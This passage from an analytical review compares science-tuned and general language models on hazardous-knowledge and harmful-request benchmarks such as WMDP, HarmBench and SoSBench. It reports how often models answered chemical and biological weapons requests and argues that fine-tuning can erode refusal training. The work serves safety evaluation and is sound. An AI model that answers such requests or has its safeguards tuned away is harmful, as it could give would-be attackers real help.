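| MolInst-Llama3-8B / Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17.5 / 13.8 | 15.1 / 11.3 | 10.9 / 12.3 | 15.3 / 12.0 | 21.0 / 12.3 | 15.0 / 12.2 |

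ChemDFM outscored Llama-2-13B-Chat by 77% to 51% on questions drawn from chemistry papers and by 64% to 24% on converting molecular names. The result is more impressive because Llama 2 is newer than the model ChemDFM was built on. However, Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 0% on one multiple-choice protein task, where guessing would have produced some correct answers. It must have been failing to answer in the required form, which probably lowered its scores on other tasks too.

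The specialists did best at generating a molecule from a description. The score is the average of the exact-match rate and a measure of chemical similarity, so a perfect score is 1. ChemDFM scored highest, at 0.849. LlaSMol scored 0.684, compared with 0.609 for GPT-4o and 0.133 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Feng and colleagues write that both specialists significantly outperformed the other models, and attribute this success to training on the same kind of task. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked between the two in their detailed scores, at 0.711.

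MolInst-Llama3-8B also had that kind of training, and it scored 0.279, while its apparent base model scored 0.378. Feng and colleagues cite the ChemDFM and LlaSMol pairs as a sign that scientific tuning is promising. They don't discuss the MolInst pair, which is the best matched of the three and the least favourable to tuning.

### Scores on toxicity, laboratory safety and refusal

The next table gives zero-shot scores, in per cent, on the six fourth-level tasks in biology and chemistry. It lists the eight specialist models first, then four general models for comparison.

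| Model | Biology: requests refused | Protein toxicity | Biology lab safety | Chemistry: requests refused | Molecular toxicity | Chemistry lab safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-13B | 74.7 | 37.9 | 64.4 | 3.7 | 37.4 | 59.9 |
| ChemLLM-20B | 3.4 | 33.5 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 46.8 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 43.4 | 22.1 | 61.1 | 1.5 | 24.4 | 50.2 |
| MolInst-Llama3-8B | 15.2 | 37.1 | 65.6 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 67.9 |
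| Galactica-30B | 0.0 | 25.9 | 57.8 | 1.1 | 21.1 | 51.5 |
| Galactica-6.7B | 0.3 | 23.8 | 35.6 | 4.0 | 26.8 | 41.8 |
| SciGLM-6B | 1.3 | 30.9 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 22.8 | 50.6 |
| LlaSMol-Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 8.5 | 28.9 | joint last | last | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 | 1.5 | 37.4 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98.3 | 38.2 | 64.4 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 67.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 98.7 | 37.4 | 46.7 | 45.4 | 27.6 | 35.9 |
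| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.4 | 58.9 | 10.8 | 38.2 | 55.7 |

No specialist model scored close to GPT-4o on protein toxicity or on either laboratory safety exam. GPT-4o and ChemDFM both scored only 37.4% on molecular toxicity. If guessing scores 25%, a model would get that result by answering about a sixth of the questions correctly and guessing the rest. ChemDFM's large lead over GPT-4 on Tox21 therefore did not carry over to a toxicity test it hadn't been trained on. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 and the two tests are scored differently, but the simplest explanation is that ChemDFM had learned a particular task and not toxicology in general.

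The overall rank for the fourth level is a poor guide to what a model knows, because a third of it depends on refusal. In biology, Llama-3-8B ranks better at this level than the specialist MolInst-Llama3-8B, with an average rank of 12.0 against 18.0. The two models score within about a point of each other on both knowledge tasks, so the gap in rank is not evidence that tuning damaged the model's knowledge of safety. They differ in how often they refused harmful biology requests, which was 98.3% of the time for Llama-3-8B and 15.2% for the specialist. In chemistry, the specialist scored slightly higher than Llama-3-8B on both knowledge tasks but still ranked lower overall.

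GPT-4o shows the same effect. It had the best score of all 26 models on chemistry laboratory safety, but its average rank at the fourth level in chemistry was only 11.0, because it refused 1.5% of the harmful requests.

A model can also rank low because it fails to answer properly. LlaSMol scored 8.5% on protein toxicity, far below random guessing, as Meditron-7B did on the NEJM cases. Feng and colleagues suggest that narrow instruction tuning overfitted models like LlaSMol, so LlaSMol may have lost the ability to answer ordinary multiple-choice questions.

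The refusal scores are also limited, because a model that replied with nonsense would count as unsafe. Researchers later measured ChemDFM's policy violation rate directly, which better indicates how readily it answers.

### How much of the gap did tuning close?

MolInst-Llama3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct are the only pair here in which the general model appears to be the specialist's actual base, so they are the right pair for calculating the share of the gap closed. GPT-4o is the frontier generalist. On biology laboratory safety:

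(65.56 − 64.44) / (86.67 − 64.44) = 1.12 / 22.23 ≈ 5%

And on protein toxicity:

(37.06 − 38.24) / (85.88 − 38.24) = −1.18 / 47.64 ≈ −2%

Feng and colleagues also tested these models with three solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the results for all four knowledge tasks under both conditions.

| Task | Solved examples | Llama-3-8B | MolInst-Llama3-8B | GPT-4o | Share of the gap closed |
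|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology lab safety | 0 | 64.4% | 65.6% | 86.7% | 5% |
| Biology lab safety | 3 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 87.1% | −15% |
| Protein toxicity | 0 | 38.2% | 37.1% | 85.9% | −2% |
| Protein toxicity | 3 | 41.4% | 38.0% | 85.3% | −8% |
| Chemistry lab safety | 0 | 67.5% | 67.9% | 85.2% | 2% |
| Chemistry lab safety | 3 | 71.8% | 68.9% | 85.9% | −20% |
| Molecular toxicity | 0 | 26.8% | 33.3% | 37.4% | 61% |
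| Molecular toxicity | 3 | 55.9% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 54% |

The small positive shares are even less meaningful than they seem. A score has to be a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so one can estimate how many questions a model answered. The zero-shot scores on biology laboratory safety all fit a set of 90 questions. Llama-3-8B would have got 58 right and the specialist 59, so the entire 5% comes from one question. The gain on chemistry laboratory safety also comes from one question, out of 237.

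With 90 questions, and assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' answers, the margin of error on the specialist's gain is about 10 points, so the share of the gap closed could be anywhere from about −40% to 50%. The protein toxicity result is much firmer because the scores are consistent with a set of 340 questions and GPT-4o's lead is very large. Under the same assumption, the share is between about −13% and 8%, so tuning left nearly all of that gap in place.

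The specialist closed 61% of the gap between Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o on molecular toxicity, the subject closest to its training. No other subject showed a large share, but this one is unreliable because GPT-4o led Llama-3-8B by only 10.6 points. The specialist's gain of 6.5 points amounts to eight questions out of 123, which is within the margin of error. GPT-4o itself scored not far above guessing, so closing most of the gap to it means little.

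The jump in every model's molecular toxicity score with three solved examples probably reflects a change in the questions. The three-example scores are consistent with the full set of 870 questions, which includes true-or-false questions, where guessing scores 50%. Feng and colleagues instead present such jumps as evidence that examples help. Six general models also seem to have answered the full set in the zero-shot test. All six scored above 40%, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 60.6%, and their scores are consistent with that set. GPT-4o, which had the same zero-shot questions as the specialists, is therefore a better comparison here than the top-ranked Claude. Within each row of the table, the three models seem to have answered the same questions, so the shares are still valid.

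This example can't settle what tuning does in general. MolInst-Llama3-8B was instruction-tuned on molecules, not further pretrained on toxicology papers, so it shouldn't be expected to have learned about toxic proteins. ChemDFM is a better test because it was trained on millions of papers. Measured from Llama-2-13B-Chat, a stand-in for its base model, ChemDFM closed about 44% of the gap to GPT-4o on biology laboratory safety and about 49% on chemistry laboratory safety, but only about 1% on protein toxicity. The laboratory safety figures are probably too high, because Llama 2 had trouble answering in the required form. Llama-3-8B, a newer general model with five billion fewer parameters and no special chemistry tuning, matched ChemDFM on the biology laboratory safety exam and beat it by almost 8 points on the chemistry one.

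### Chemical emergencies

A later benchmark tested whether language models could help emergency crews deal with spills and leaks of hazardous materials. In November 2025, Surana and colleagues published results for four general models (GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B, Phi-4 and the very small Phi-3) and two specialized models (ChemLLM-7B and the medical model Med42-70B). The models had to translate between chemical names and notations, give safety advice that matched the official American guidebook for first responders, and answer 865 questions from online practice quizzes on hazardous materials.

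GPT-4o had the highest average, 71.4. The two specialist models, Med42 and ChemLLM, scored 68.0 and 62.0, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 67.2. GPT-4o led the specialists by more on the quizzes, where it answered 63.9% correctly, compared with 58.0% for Med42 and 47.3% for ChemLLM, the lowest score of the six models. All the models did worst on the quizzes about chemical safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, with an average of 46.5%.

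ChemLLM's overall average overstates its performance, because one of the five components measures how closely the wording of a model's advice resembles the guidebook's, and ChemLLM did well on that. Without this component, ChemLLM falls to last place, behind Phi-3, which has about half as many parameters. Med42 also falls behind Llama-3.1-70B. ChemLLM was the worst at translating between formal chemical notations, which a chemistry model is supposed to be good at. When its advice included a quantity, such as an evacuation distance, the number was typically far too high. Its average error was 120 times the correct value, compared with twice the correct value for GPT-4o.

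Surana and colleagues suspect that domain training made the specialists lose some of the general knowledge needed in emergencies. They did not test the specialists' base models, InternLM2-7B and Llama-2-70B, so this was not a matched comparison. GPT-4o was no longer a frontier model by then, and the two specialists predated chemistry models trained to reason, such as ether0.

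## Science-specialised models on the WMDP test, 2024 to 2025

WMDP's questions are much more closely related to weapons than toxicity labels or laboratory safety exams are. In 2025, researchers at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran the test on four science-tuned models and three general ones. The best specialist, Galactica-120B, scored below the best generalist by 24 points in biology and 27 in chemistry. A general model with 7 billion parameters had reached Galactica's level by early 2024. Some of the other specialists' low scores are due more to trouble with the answer format than to lack of knowledge. The biology questions are also flawed, because strong general models can answer nearly a third of them from the answer options alone.

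### The construction of WMDP

Li and colleagues assembled a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and companies, and spent over $200,000 on the WMDP questions. The experts began with threat models, which set out the stages of an attack, and then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

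A public test cannot contain the most dangerous knowledge, so the experts aimed for the level just below it, well above textbook biology but short of instructions for a weapon. They wrote about three kinds of material:

- precursors, which come before the hazardous knowledge, as published research on enhanced pathogens comes before the design of a new one
- neighbours, which lie close to the hazardous knowledge, in chemistry topics that range from harmless to highly sensitive
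- components, which are individual parts that an attacker would have to combine

Li and colleagues immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the test against US export controls. The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test.

The 1,273 biology questions cover six areas, including dual-use virology (228 questions) and research on enhanced pathogens (233). Of the 408 chemistry questions, 127 are about the general properties of the substances and 78 are about synthesis, but only 19 are about purification. An overall chemistry score therefore gives little information about any single stage. Developers still use both sets, for example in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

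Li and colleagues designed WMDP to give outside researchers a public measure of hazardous knowledge, since AI companies kept most of their own tests private. They also meant it to help researchers develop unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a finished model. In one experiment, unlearning cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small general model, from 63.7% to 31.2%. Its average on the general exam collection MMLU fell by only one point, but its score on MMLU's virology exam dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. WMDP's biology questions evidently overlap a great deal with ordinary virology, so a specialist model that had learned much from legitimate virology papers should do well on them.

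The team used the private questions to check whether WMDP works as a proxy. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private set as on the public one, both before and after unlearning. This is evidence that the public questions track more sensitive knowledge of the same kind, but it comes from a single small model, and the private questions are also multiple-choice. The comparison doesn't connect either score to success in a laboratory.

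A common objection to such tests is that attackers are limited mainly by materials and equipment, not knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourced laboratory work may ease those limits, and that some knowledge helps people get around them.

### Four specialists against three generalists

Herron, Yin and Wang (2025), in *SciTrust 2.0*, made the most direct comparison of science-tuned and general models on WMDP. They tested four specialists:

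- Galactica-120B, the largest version of Meta's 2022 model
- FORGE-L, a 25.6-billion-parameter model that Oak Ridge trained from scratch on 257 billion tokens from more than 200 million scientific articles
- SciGLM-6B, which its developers fine-tuned on physics, chemistry and mathematics from textbooks and problem sets
- Darwin1.5-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B tuned on materials science and chemistry

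The general-purpose models were OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, all released in the first half of 2025. Scout is an open-weight model with 109 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. The team ran each test four times, but only once on the two commercial models because of the cost. It also gave the open models a second version of each test, with two solved examples in the prompt.

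| Model | Biology, no examples | Biology, two examples | Chemistry, no examples | Chemistry, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.35% | – | 72.06% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.74% | – | 69.36% | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 65.67% | 81.57% | 49.75% | 65.72% |
| Galactica-120B | 62.80% | 62.95% | 44.93% | 40.75% |
| SciGLM-6B | 47.90% | 61.41% | 38.73% | 43.41% |
| Darwin1.5-7B | 37.45% | 42.54% | 15.99% | 27.04% |
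| FORGE-L | 11.65% | 26.91% | 13.08% | 24.16% |

Herron and colleagues rank Galactica third overall in their text. It was fourth by their own scores, because Llama 4 Scout beat it in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without examples.

The gap looks larger after correcting for guessing. Galactica's better score in each subject becomes about 51% in biology and 27% in chemistry, compared with 83% and 63% for o4-mini.

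With two examples, Galactica scored about the same as SciGLM-6B despite having twenty times as many parameters. It led by 1.5 points in biology and trailed by 2.7 points in chemistry, and both differences could easily be chance. Because Galactica is not a small model, even a score near the frontier would have been poor support for the fear that tuning can make a small model dangerous.

### The missing base models

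These scores do not show what scientific training added. Galactica and FORGE-L have no base models to compare against, and Herron and colleagues did not test the base models of SciGLM and Darwin, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the gap tuning closed.

The closest substitutes are the general models that Li and colleagues tested in 2024.

| General model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
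| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 45.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 55.2% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 64.7% |

Zephyr-7B matched Galactica in both subjects with about a seventeenth of the parameters. The comparison is rough because the two teams probably scored answers differently. Li's team took the letter each model rated most probable as its answer. A model with no knowledge of the subject would score about 25% that way, but FORGE-L scored 11.65%, which suggests that the Oak Ridge team scored the text each model wrote. A correct answer written in an unexpected form would then be marked wrong.

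The generalists may also have had an unfair advantage, because WMDP has been public since March 2024 and its questions could have been in the 2025 models' training data, but not in Galactica's. However, GPT-4's scores come from the paper that introduced the test, and it still led Galactica by about 19 points in biology and 20 in chemistry. Leaked questions therefore cannot explain most of the generalists' lead.

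The WMDP experts drew on papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, to write the biology questions. Galactica had an advantage on these questions because it had probably been trained several times on many of those papers or closely related ones. This was enough for a respectable score, but general models with far fewer parameters scored as well or better.

SciGLM's developers tuned it on chemistry but not biology, so it offers a rough check on the effect of chemistry tuning. If the tuning had taught it much of what WMDP tests, its chemistry score should be unusually close to its biology score. Every model scores lower on chemistry, but SciGLM's best chemistry score was 18.0 points below its best biology score, compared with gaps of 17.9 points for Zephyr-7B and 17.5 for GPT-4. The tuning therefore had no visible effect on the gap, though a matched comparison could still reveal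 a small gain.

### Ignorance or the wrong answer format?

Herron and colleagues also gave the models SciQ, an easy multiple-choice science test, which helps show whether a low WMDP score means a lack of knowledge. The models also wrote free-form answers to science questions, which GPT-4o graded from 0 to 1.

| Model | SciQ, no examples | SciQ, two examples | Written biology answers | Written chemistry answers |
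|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.05% | – | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.30% | – | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 31.36% | 96.73% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Galactica-120B | 85.41% | 79.72% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SciGLM-6B | 86.86% | 89.37% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Darwin1.5-7B | 17.03% | 64.42% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| FORGE-L | 14.89% | 26.15% | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 31% to 97% when its prompt included two solved examples. A model cannot learn science from two examples, so the lower score must have come from answers in the wrong form rather than a lack of knowledge. Scout's 16-point rise on WMDP biology probably has the same cause, which makes the higher score the fairer one.

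FORGE-L scored well below chance on SciQ, a multiple-choice test of school-level science, when given no examples, and about at chance when given some. A model that does this badly on SciQ cannot show hazardous knowledge on a multiple-choice test, even if it has it. Yet FORGE-L's written answers were the best of the four specialised models. Herron and colleagues suggest that the low WMDP scores of FORGE-L and Darwin mean less potential for misuse, but that conclusion is unsafe for FORGE-L because its score contains almost no information. Two of the three researchers had helped to build FORGE, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

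Darwin is harder to judge. With two examples it answered 64% of the SciQ questions correctly, so it could use the format at least some of the time, and its 42.5% on WMDP biology may understate its knowledge of the subject. Its best chemistry score, 27.0%, is within the margin of error of guessing, which is surprising for a model tuned on chemistry. But Darwin's results on other tests are erratic. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard graduate-level questions, it scored 54% without examples, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 41%, but 13% with examples. A 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have beaten Claude through greater knowledge, so its answers may have been scored incorrectly.

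Galactica and SciGLM both did well on SciQ, so the answer format probably lowered their WMDP scores less. But some of Galactica's other scores differ from Meta's reported results by too much to be chance. It got 37% on college biology without examples, where Meta had reported 69%, and 65% on college chemistry, where Meta had reported 46%. Galactica's WMDP scores look plausible beside those of other models, but the test needs to be repeated with standard scoring before anyone relies on the exact figures.

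The models rank differently on written answers than on WMDP. Galactica had the highest WMDP biology score of the specialists but the lowest grade for written biology, so it was much better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. This difference matters because someone looking for help with a difficult project needs explanations. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and reference answers, which may have favoured OpenAI's o4-mini, but that would not explain why Galactica came below the other specialists.

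### Responses to requests about weapons

The same study measured willingness to help. Herron and colleagues used part of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and recorded how often each model gave a harmful answer. In the category that covers chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the rates were:

| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| SciGLM-6B | 91.96% |
| FORGE-L | 69.64% |
| Galactica-120B | 56.25% |
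| Darwin1.5-7B | 14.29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.57% |
| o4-mini | 0.00% |

Claude's rate is exactly one in 28, and all the other rates also fit a set of 28 requests. With so few requests, Galactica's rate has a margin of error of roughly 18 points, and the difference between Galactica and FORGE-L could be due to chance. The difference between SciGLM and the commercial models is far too large to be due to chance.

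FORGE-L gave harmful answers to about 70% of the requests although it had scored no better than chance on WMDP, so this rate doesn't measure its hazardous knowledge. Darwin's low rate could reflect either refusals or frequent failures to produce a usable answer.

SciGLM gave harmful answers most often but had a middling WMDP score, while o4-mini scored highest and gave no harmful answers. None of the four specialist models was the obvious choice for someone who wanted an open model with as much hazardous knowledge as possible. Llama 4 Scout scored 81.6% on the biology questions, close to Claude's score, and anyone who downloads it can retrain it to refuse less often.

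### Shortcuts in the biology questions

A model can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the answer, for instance because the correct option is longer or more carefully worded than the others. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens in WMDP's biology questions, because they needed a reliable way to test models trained on data without hazardous biology. They found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

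They then showed three general models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right one 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Meta says Llama 3.3's training data ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues used these results to divide the test. All three models had picked the right option for 405 questions (32%). If they had been guessing independently, that would have happened about 20 times. The researchers call those 405 the shortcut questions and the remaining 868 the robust set.

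They also made a cloze version, which gives the model the question without the answer options, so it cannot compare them or pick the odd one out. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each of the four answers, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The team excluded 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076. Guessing still gives about 25%.

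| General model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust set | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 46.28% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 87.16% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 86.67% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 87.65% | 56.45% | 45.35% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 85.68% | 53.69% | 38.10% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
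| The team's own 6.9B model | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.43% on the full test, 64.63% on the robust set and 46.28% on the cloze version. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to 63%, 53% and 28%. The usual way of reporting WMDP could therefore make a small model's knowledge look more than twice as great as the cloze version does.

Both of the stricter measures are imperfect. A model with knowledge of biology can sometimes pick out the one true statement among three false ones without the question, so the shortcut set must include some questions that models answered from knowledge. Removing that set also removes some of the easier questions. The cloze version may be too harsh, because a model that has learned a fact can still give a higher probability to a wrong answer that is phrased more naturally. A model's actual knowledge probably lies somewhere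 between its cloze score and its full score.

### What the audit means for small specialists

Neither study tested a science-tuned model on the robust or cloze versions, but Galactica's robust score can be roughly estimated from the overall scores. Galactica scored 62.95% overall, between the two Gemma-3 4B models, which got 80% and 86% of the shortcut questions right. If Galactica did about as well on those questions, it would score between 52% and 55% on the robust set.

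A lower limit for o4-mini is easy to calculate. Even if it got all 405 shortcut questions right, its score on the robust set would be

(0.8735 × 1,273 − 405) / 868 ≈ 0.814

or 81.4%. The gap between Galactica and o4-mini would then be at least 26 points on the robust set, compared with 24 on the full test. Shortcuts inflate everyone's scores, but they make weaker models look slightly closer to the frontier than they are. No such calculation is possible for the cloze version, which requires the probability a model gives to a particular text. Companies do not generally provide that for their closed models.

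The table also shows that a small general model can outscore both leading specialists. Gemma-3 4B Instruct, with 4 billion parameters, matched Galactica's total, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat that total by more than 9 points. Differences in scoring make the exact gaps uncertain, but only very large differences would reverse Llama's lead.

Practice with multiple-choice questions can also raise a WMDP score. O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after filtering out those that might teach hazardous biology, and both models gained about 2 points on the robust set. Developers often tune specialist models on exam questions, so a specialist that beats its base model by 2 or 3 points on WMDP may have become better at taking tests without learning anything about weapons. The robust set reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A gain on the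 cloze version as well would be more convincing evidence of hazardous knowledge.

The audit did not extend to the 408 chemistry questions, which may have shortcuts of their own.

### How familiar toxic compounds are to open models

The cloze version relies on how probable a model finds a piece of text. *Is My Language Model a Biohazard?*, a 2025 study, applied the same idea to the structures of chemicals. It measured perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, where the model gives each token the probability pᵢ,

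perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity is 10 if a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, and 1 if it predicts every token with certainty. Lower values mean the text is more familiar or more predictable.

*Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* measured the perplexity of twelve open-weight models on 2,000 compounds, half of them toxic. All twelve had lower perplexity on the toxic compounds, and the difference was statistically significant. The paper interprets this as a bias in the models' core knowledge and warns that the bias could improve their performance on tasks with hazardous materials.

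The agreement among twelve models makes a real pattern likely, but its cause is less clear. Regulators, doctors and manufacturers write a lot about toxic substances, so the structures of these substances may appear more often in training data. The study mentions patterns in the data as a possible cause. A structure can also be predictable because it is short or repetitive. Separating these explanations would require comparing toxic and harmless compounds that are similarly complex and written about equally often.

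The study counted chemicals as "toxic" if they carried the international "health hazard" label, which covers dangers such as cancer and organ damage. Many ordinary industrial chemicals carry this label. Substances that can kill quickly in small doses have a different one, the skull and crossbones, although some substances carry both. A model's familiarity with "health hazard" chemicals is therefore weak evidence that it knows about chemical weapons.

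Even for a true weapon agent, low perplexity would show only that the model could easily predict the written structure. It would not show that the model could identify the substance as poisonous, let alone explain how to make or use it. The result also doesn't show which of the twelve models has the most knowledge, because they divide text into tokens differently and their perplexities are not directly comparable.

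Perplexity could be more useful for comparing a specialist with its base model. The two usually split text into tokens the same way, so researchers could check whether tuning had lowered perplexity more for hazardous compounds than for harmless ones. Perplexity can also be measured on models that cannot follow instructions or answer multiple-choice questions, so researchers could use it to learn something about specialists like FORGE-L that fail ordinary tests.

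## Willingness to answer dangerous requests, 2025 to 2026

A model with little hazardous knowledge may still answer dangerous requests. In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) sent 3,000 such requests to six specialist models and 26 general ones. The specialists' answers broke safety policy 59% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-5 and 11% for the most cautious version of Claude. But open general models broke policy about as often as the specialists, and the few comparisons between specialists and related general models give mixed results on whether scientific tuning weakens safeguards.

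### How SoSBench works

Each of six fields (biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology) has 500 requests. Jiang and colleagues started from items that official regulations and standards list as hazardous. The chemistry items have the highest ratings for flammability and instability in a US fire-safety standard, so the chemistry requests are mostly about fire and explosives, not poisons. The biology items are infectious and parasitic diseases.

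The team added formulas, trade names and other terms that an expert would recognise. They then used GPT-4o-mini to work the items into requests meant to look innocent to a layperson.

Many of the requests have little to do with weapons. The largest category, at 37%, is "misuse writing", while 24% ask for instructions or procedures and only 0.2% ask for plain facts. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a SoSBench request for a guide, with testimonials, promoting home remedies for a skin infection. A model that wrote the guide would break policy without revealing dangerous biology.

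GPT-5 judged whether each answer violated policy. An answer violates policy if it gives steps, quantities or sourcing advice for a harmful activity, or simply goes along with the harmful aim, even if it is only partly correct. Refusals, warnings and safe alternatives are not violations. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on about 85% of a set of test answers, so small differences between models mean little.

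*SciSafeEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, includes molecules, proteins and genomes in their own notations as well as ordinary text. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests in English may not detect the same danger in a string of chemical symbols. This risk matters more for specialist models, which are often trained to read such strings. But Jiang and colleagues point out that many SciSafeEval tasks, such as classification, are low-hazard, so compliance with them is weak evidence about serious misuse.

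### Specialists and generalists on the same requests

The table gives policy violation rates for the six specialists and a selection of the general models. Lower is safer.

| Model | Type | Biology | Chemistry | All six fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with thinking | closed general | 5.6% | 15.8% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | closed general | 10.8% | 12.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open general | 40.8% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
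| Llama 4 Scout | open general | 48.8% | 43.6% | 58.1% |
| ChemDFM-8B | specialist (chemistry) | 55.0% | 45.4% | 59.3% |
| PsychoCounsel-Llama3-8B | specialist (psychology) | 56.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% |
| ShiningValiant2-70B | specialist (science) | 65.6% | 69.0% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | open general | 68.0% | 56.0% | 71.9% |
| Intern-S1 | specialist (science) | 67.0% | 63.8% | 72.9% |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | specialist (medicine) | 67.4% | 78.8% | 75.2% |
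| DeepSeek-V3 | open general | 85.6% | 60.0% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | open general | 85.2% | 76.0% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open general | 81.4% | 83.4% | 84.9% |
| BioMistral-7B | specialist (biomedicine) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 91.5% |

Jiang and colleagues correctly conclude that domain expertise brings no added safety. They also describe open specialists as markedly under-aligned, meaning that these models have had too little safety training. That is true compared with Claude or GPT-5, but not compared with other open models. The six specialists average 72% and the 11 open general models in the main comparison average 70%, while the 15 closed ones average much lower, at 35%.

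ChemDFM is the clearest example of chemistry tuning not making a model unusually willing to answer dangerous requests. Seven of the 11 open generalists, including DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B, violated policy more often than ChemDFM, and all seven have far more parameters. ChemDFM also had a lower violation rate than Llama 3.3 70B on the chemistry requests, where tuning might be expected to increase violations most.

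That result is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' finding that the older ChemDFM-13B refused almost no harmful chemistry requests. The two versions have different base models, and Feng's requests were about hazardous substances in general. A low violation rate can also reflect weak answers. Jiang and colleagues tried to check this by asking five models whether they had the knowledge needed to answer harmless questions about the same terms. The models usually answered yes, which suggests that most safe answers were deliberate, but models' reports of their own knowledge are not very reliable.

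BioMistral had the highest rate in the table, and Jiang and colleagues call it the most harmful model they evaluated. However, their results on model size include a 1.5-billion-parameter general model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, that did worse, violating policy 94.8% of the time.

### Does tuning wear away safety training?

Jiang and colleagues suggest two causes for the specialists' high rates. One is erosion, in which training on scientific material overwrites a general model's habit of refusing, as it can overwrite other abilities. Even harmless material can have this effect if it consists of thousands of requests that all receive an answer, because the model then sees no examples of refusal. They cite *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which found that even well-intentioned tuning can weaken safeguards.

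The other cause applies to specialist models built from a plain pretrained model, which has never learned to refuse requests and so has no safeguards to erode. Developers teach these specialists to follow instructions but give them too little safety training. Jiang and colleagues offer Med-LLaMA as an example.

Separating the two causes requires a matched comparison, which SoSBench does not include. Comparisons with the closest general models in SoSBench lead to three different conclusions.

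| Specialist | Nearest general model tested | Specialist's rate | General model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiningValiant2-70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 71.8% | 54.5% |
| BioMistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Intern-S1 | Qwen3-235B | 72.9% | 83.8% |

ShiningValiant2 fits the erosion explanation. Its developers fine-tuned it from the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, and its rate of answering dangerous requests is 17 points higher than that of Llama 3.3 70B, a later release of the same size. The effect of fine-tuning could be larger than this gap, because Llama 3.1 70B refused 38% of harmful requests in a separate test by Zhu and colleagues, compared with 19% for Llama 3.3 70B.

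BioMistral's high rate probably has little to do with its training on biomedical papers. Zephyr, a general chat model also built on Mistral 7B, differed from it by 1.2 points, which could be chance. BioMistral's base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, refused only about a third of Feng's harmful biology requests, so its safeguards were already weak and tuning could not have removed much.

Intern-S1, by contrast, violated policy 11 points less often than the general Qwen3-235B. The Shanghai AI Laboratory made it by further training a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a huge amount of data, about half of it scientific. The laboratory also did its own instruction training, which may have made up for any erosion of the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

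SciKnowEval still provides the strongest evidence that ordinary domain tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In its tests, the molecule-tuned MolInst-Llama3-8B refused far fewer harmful biology requests than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The size of the effect depends on how firmly the base model refused and on what the developers did after tuning.

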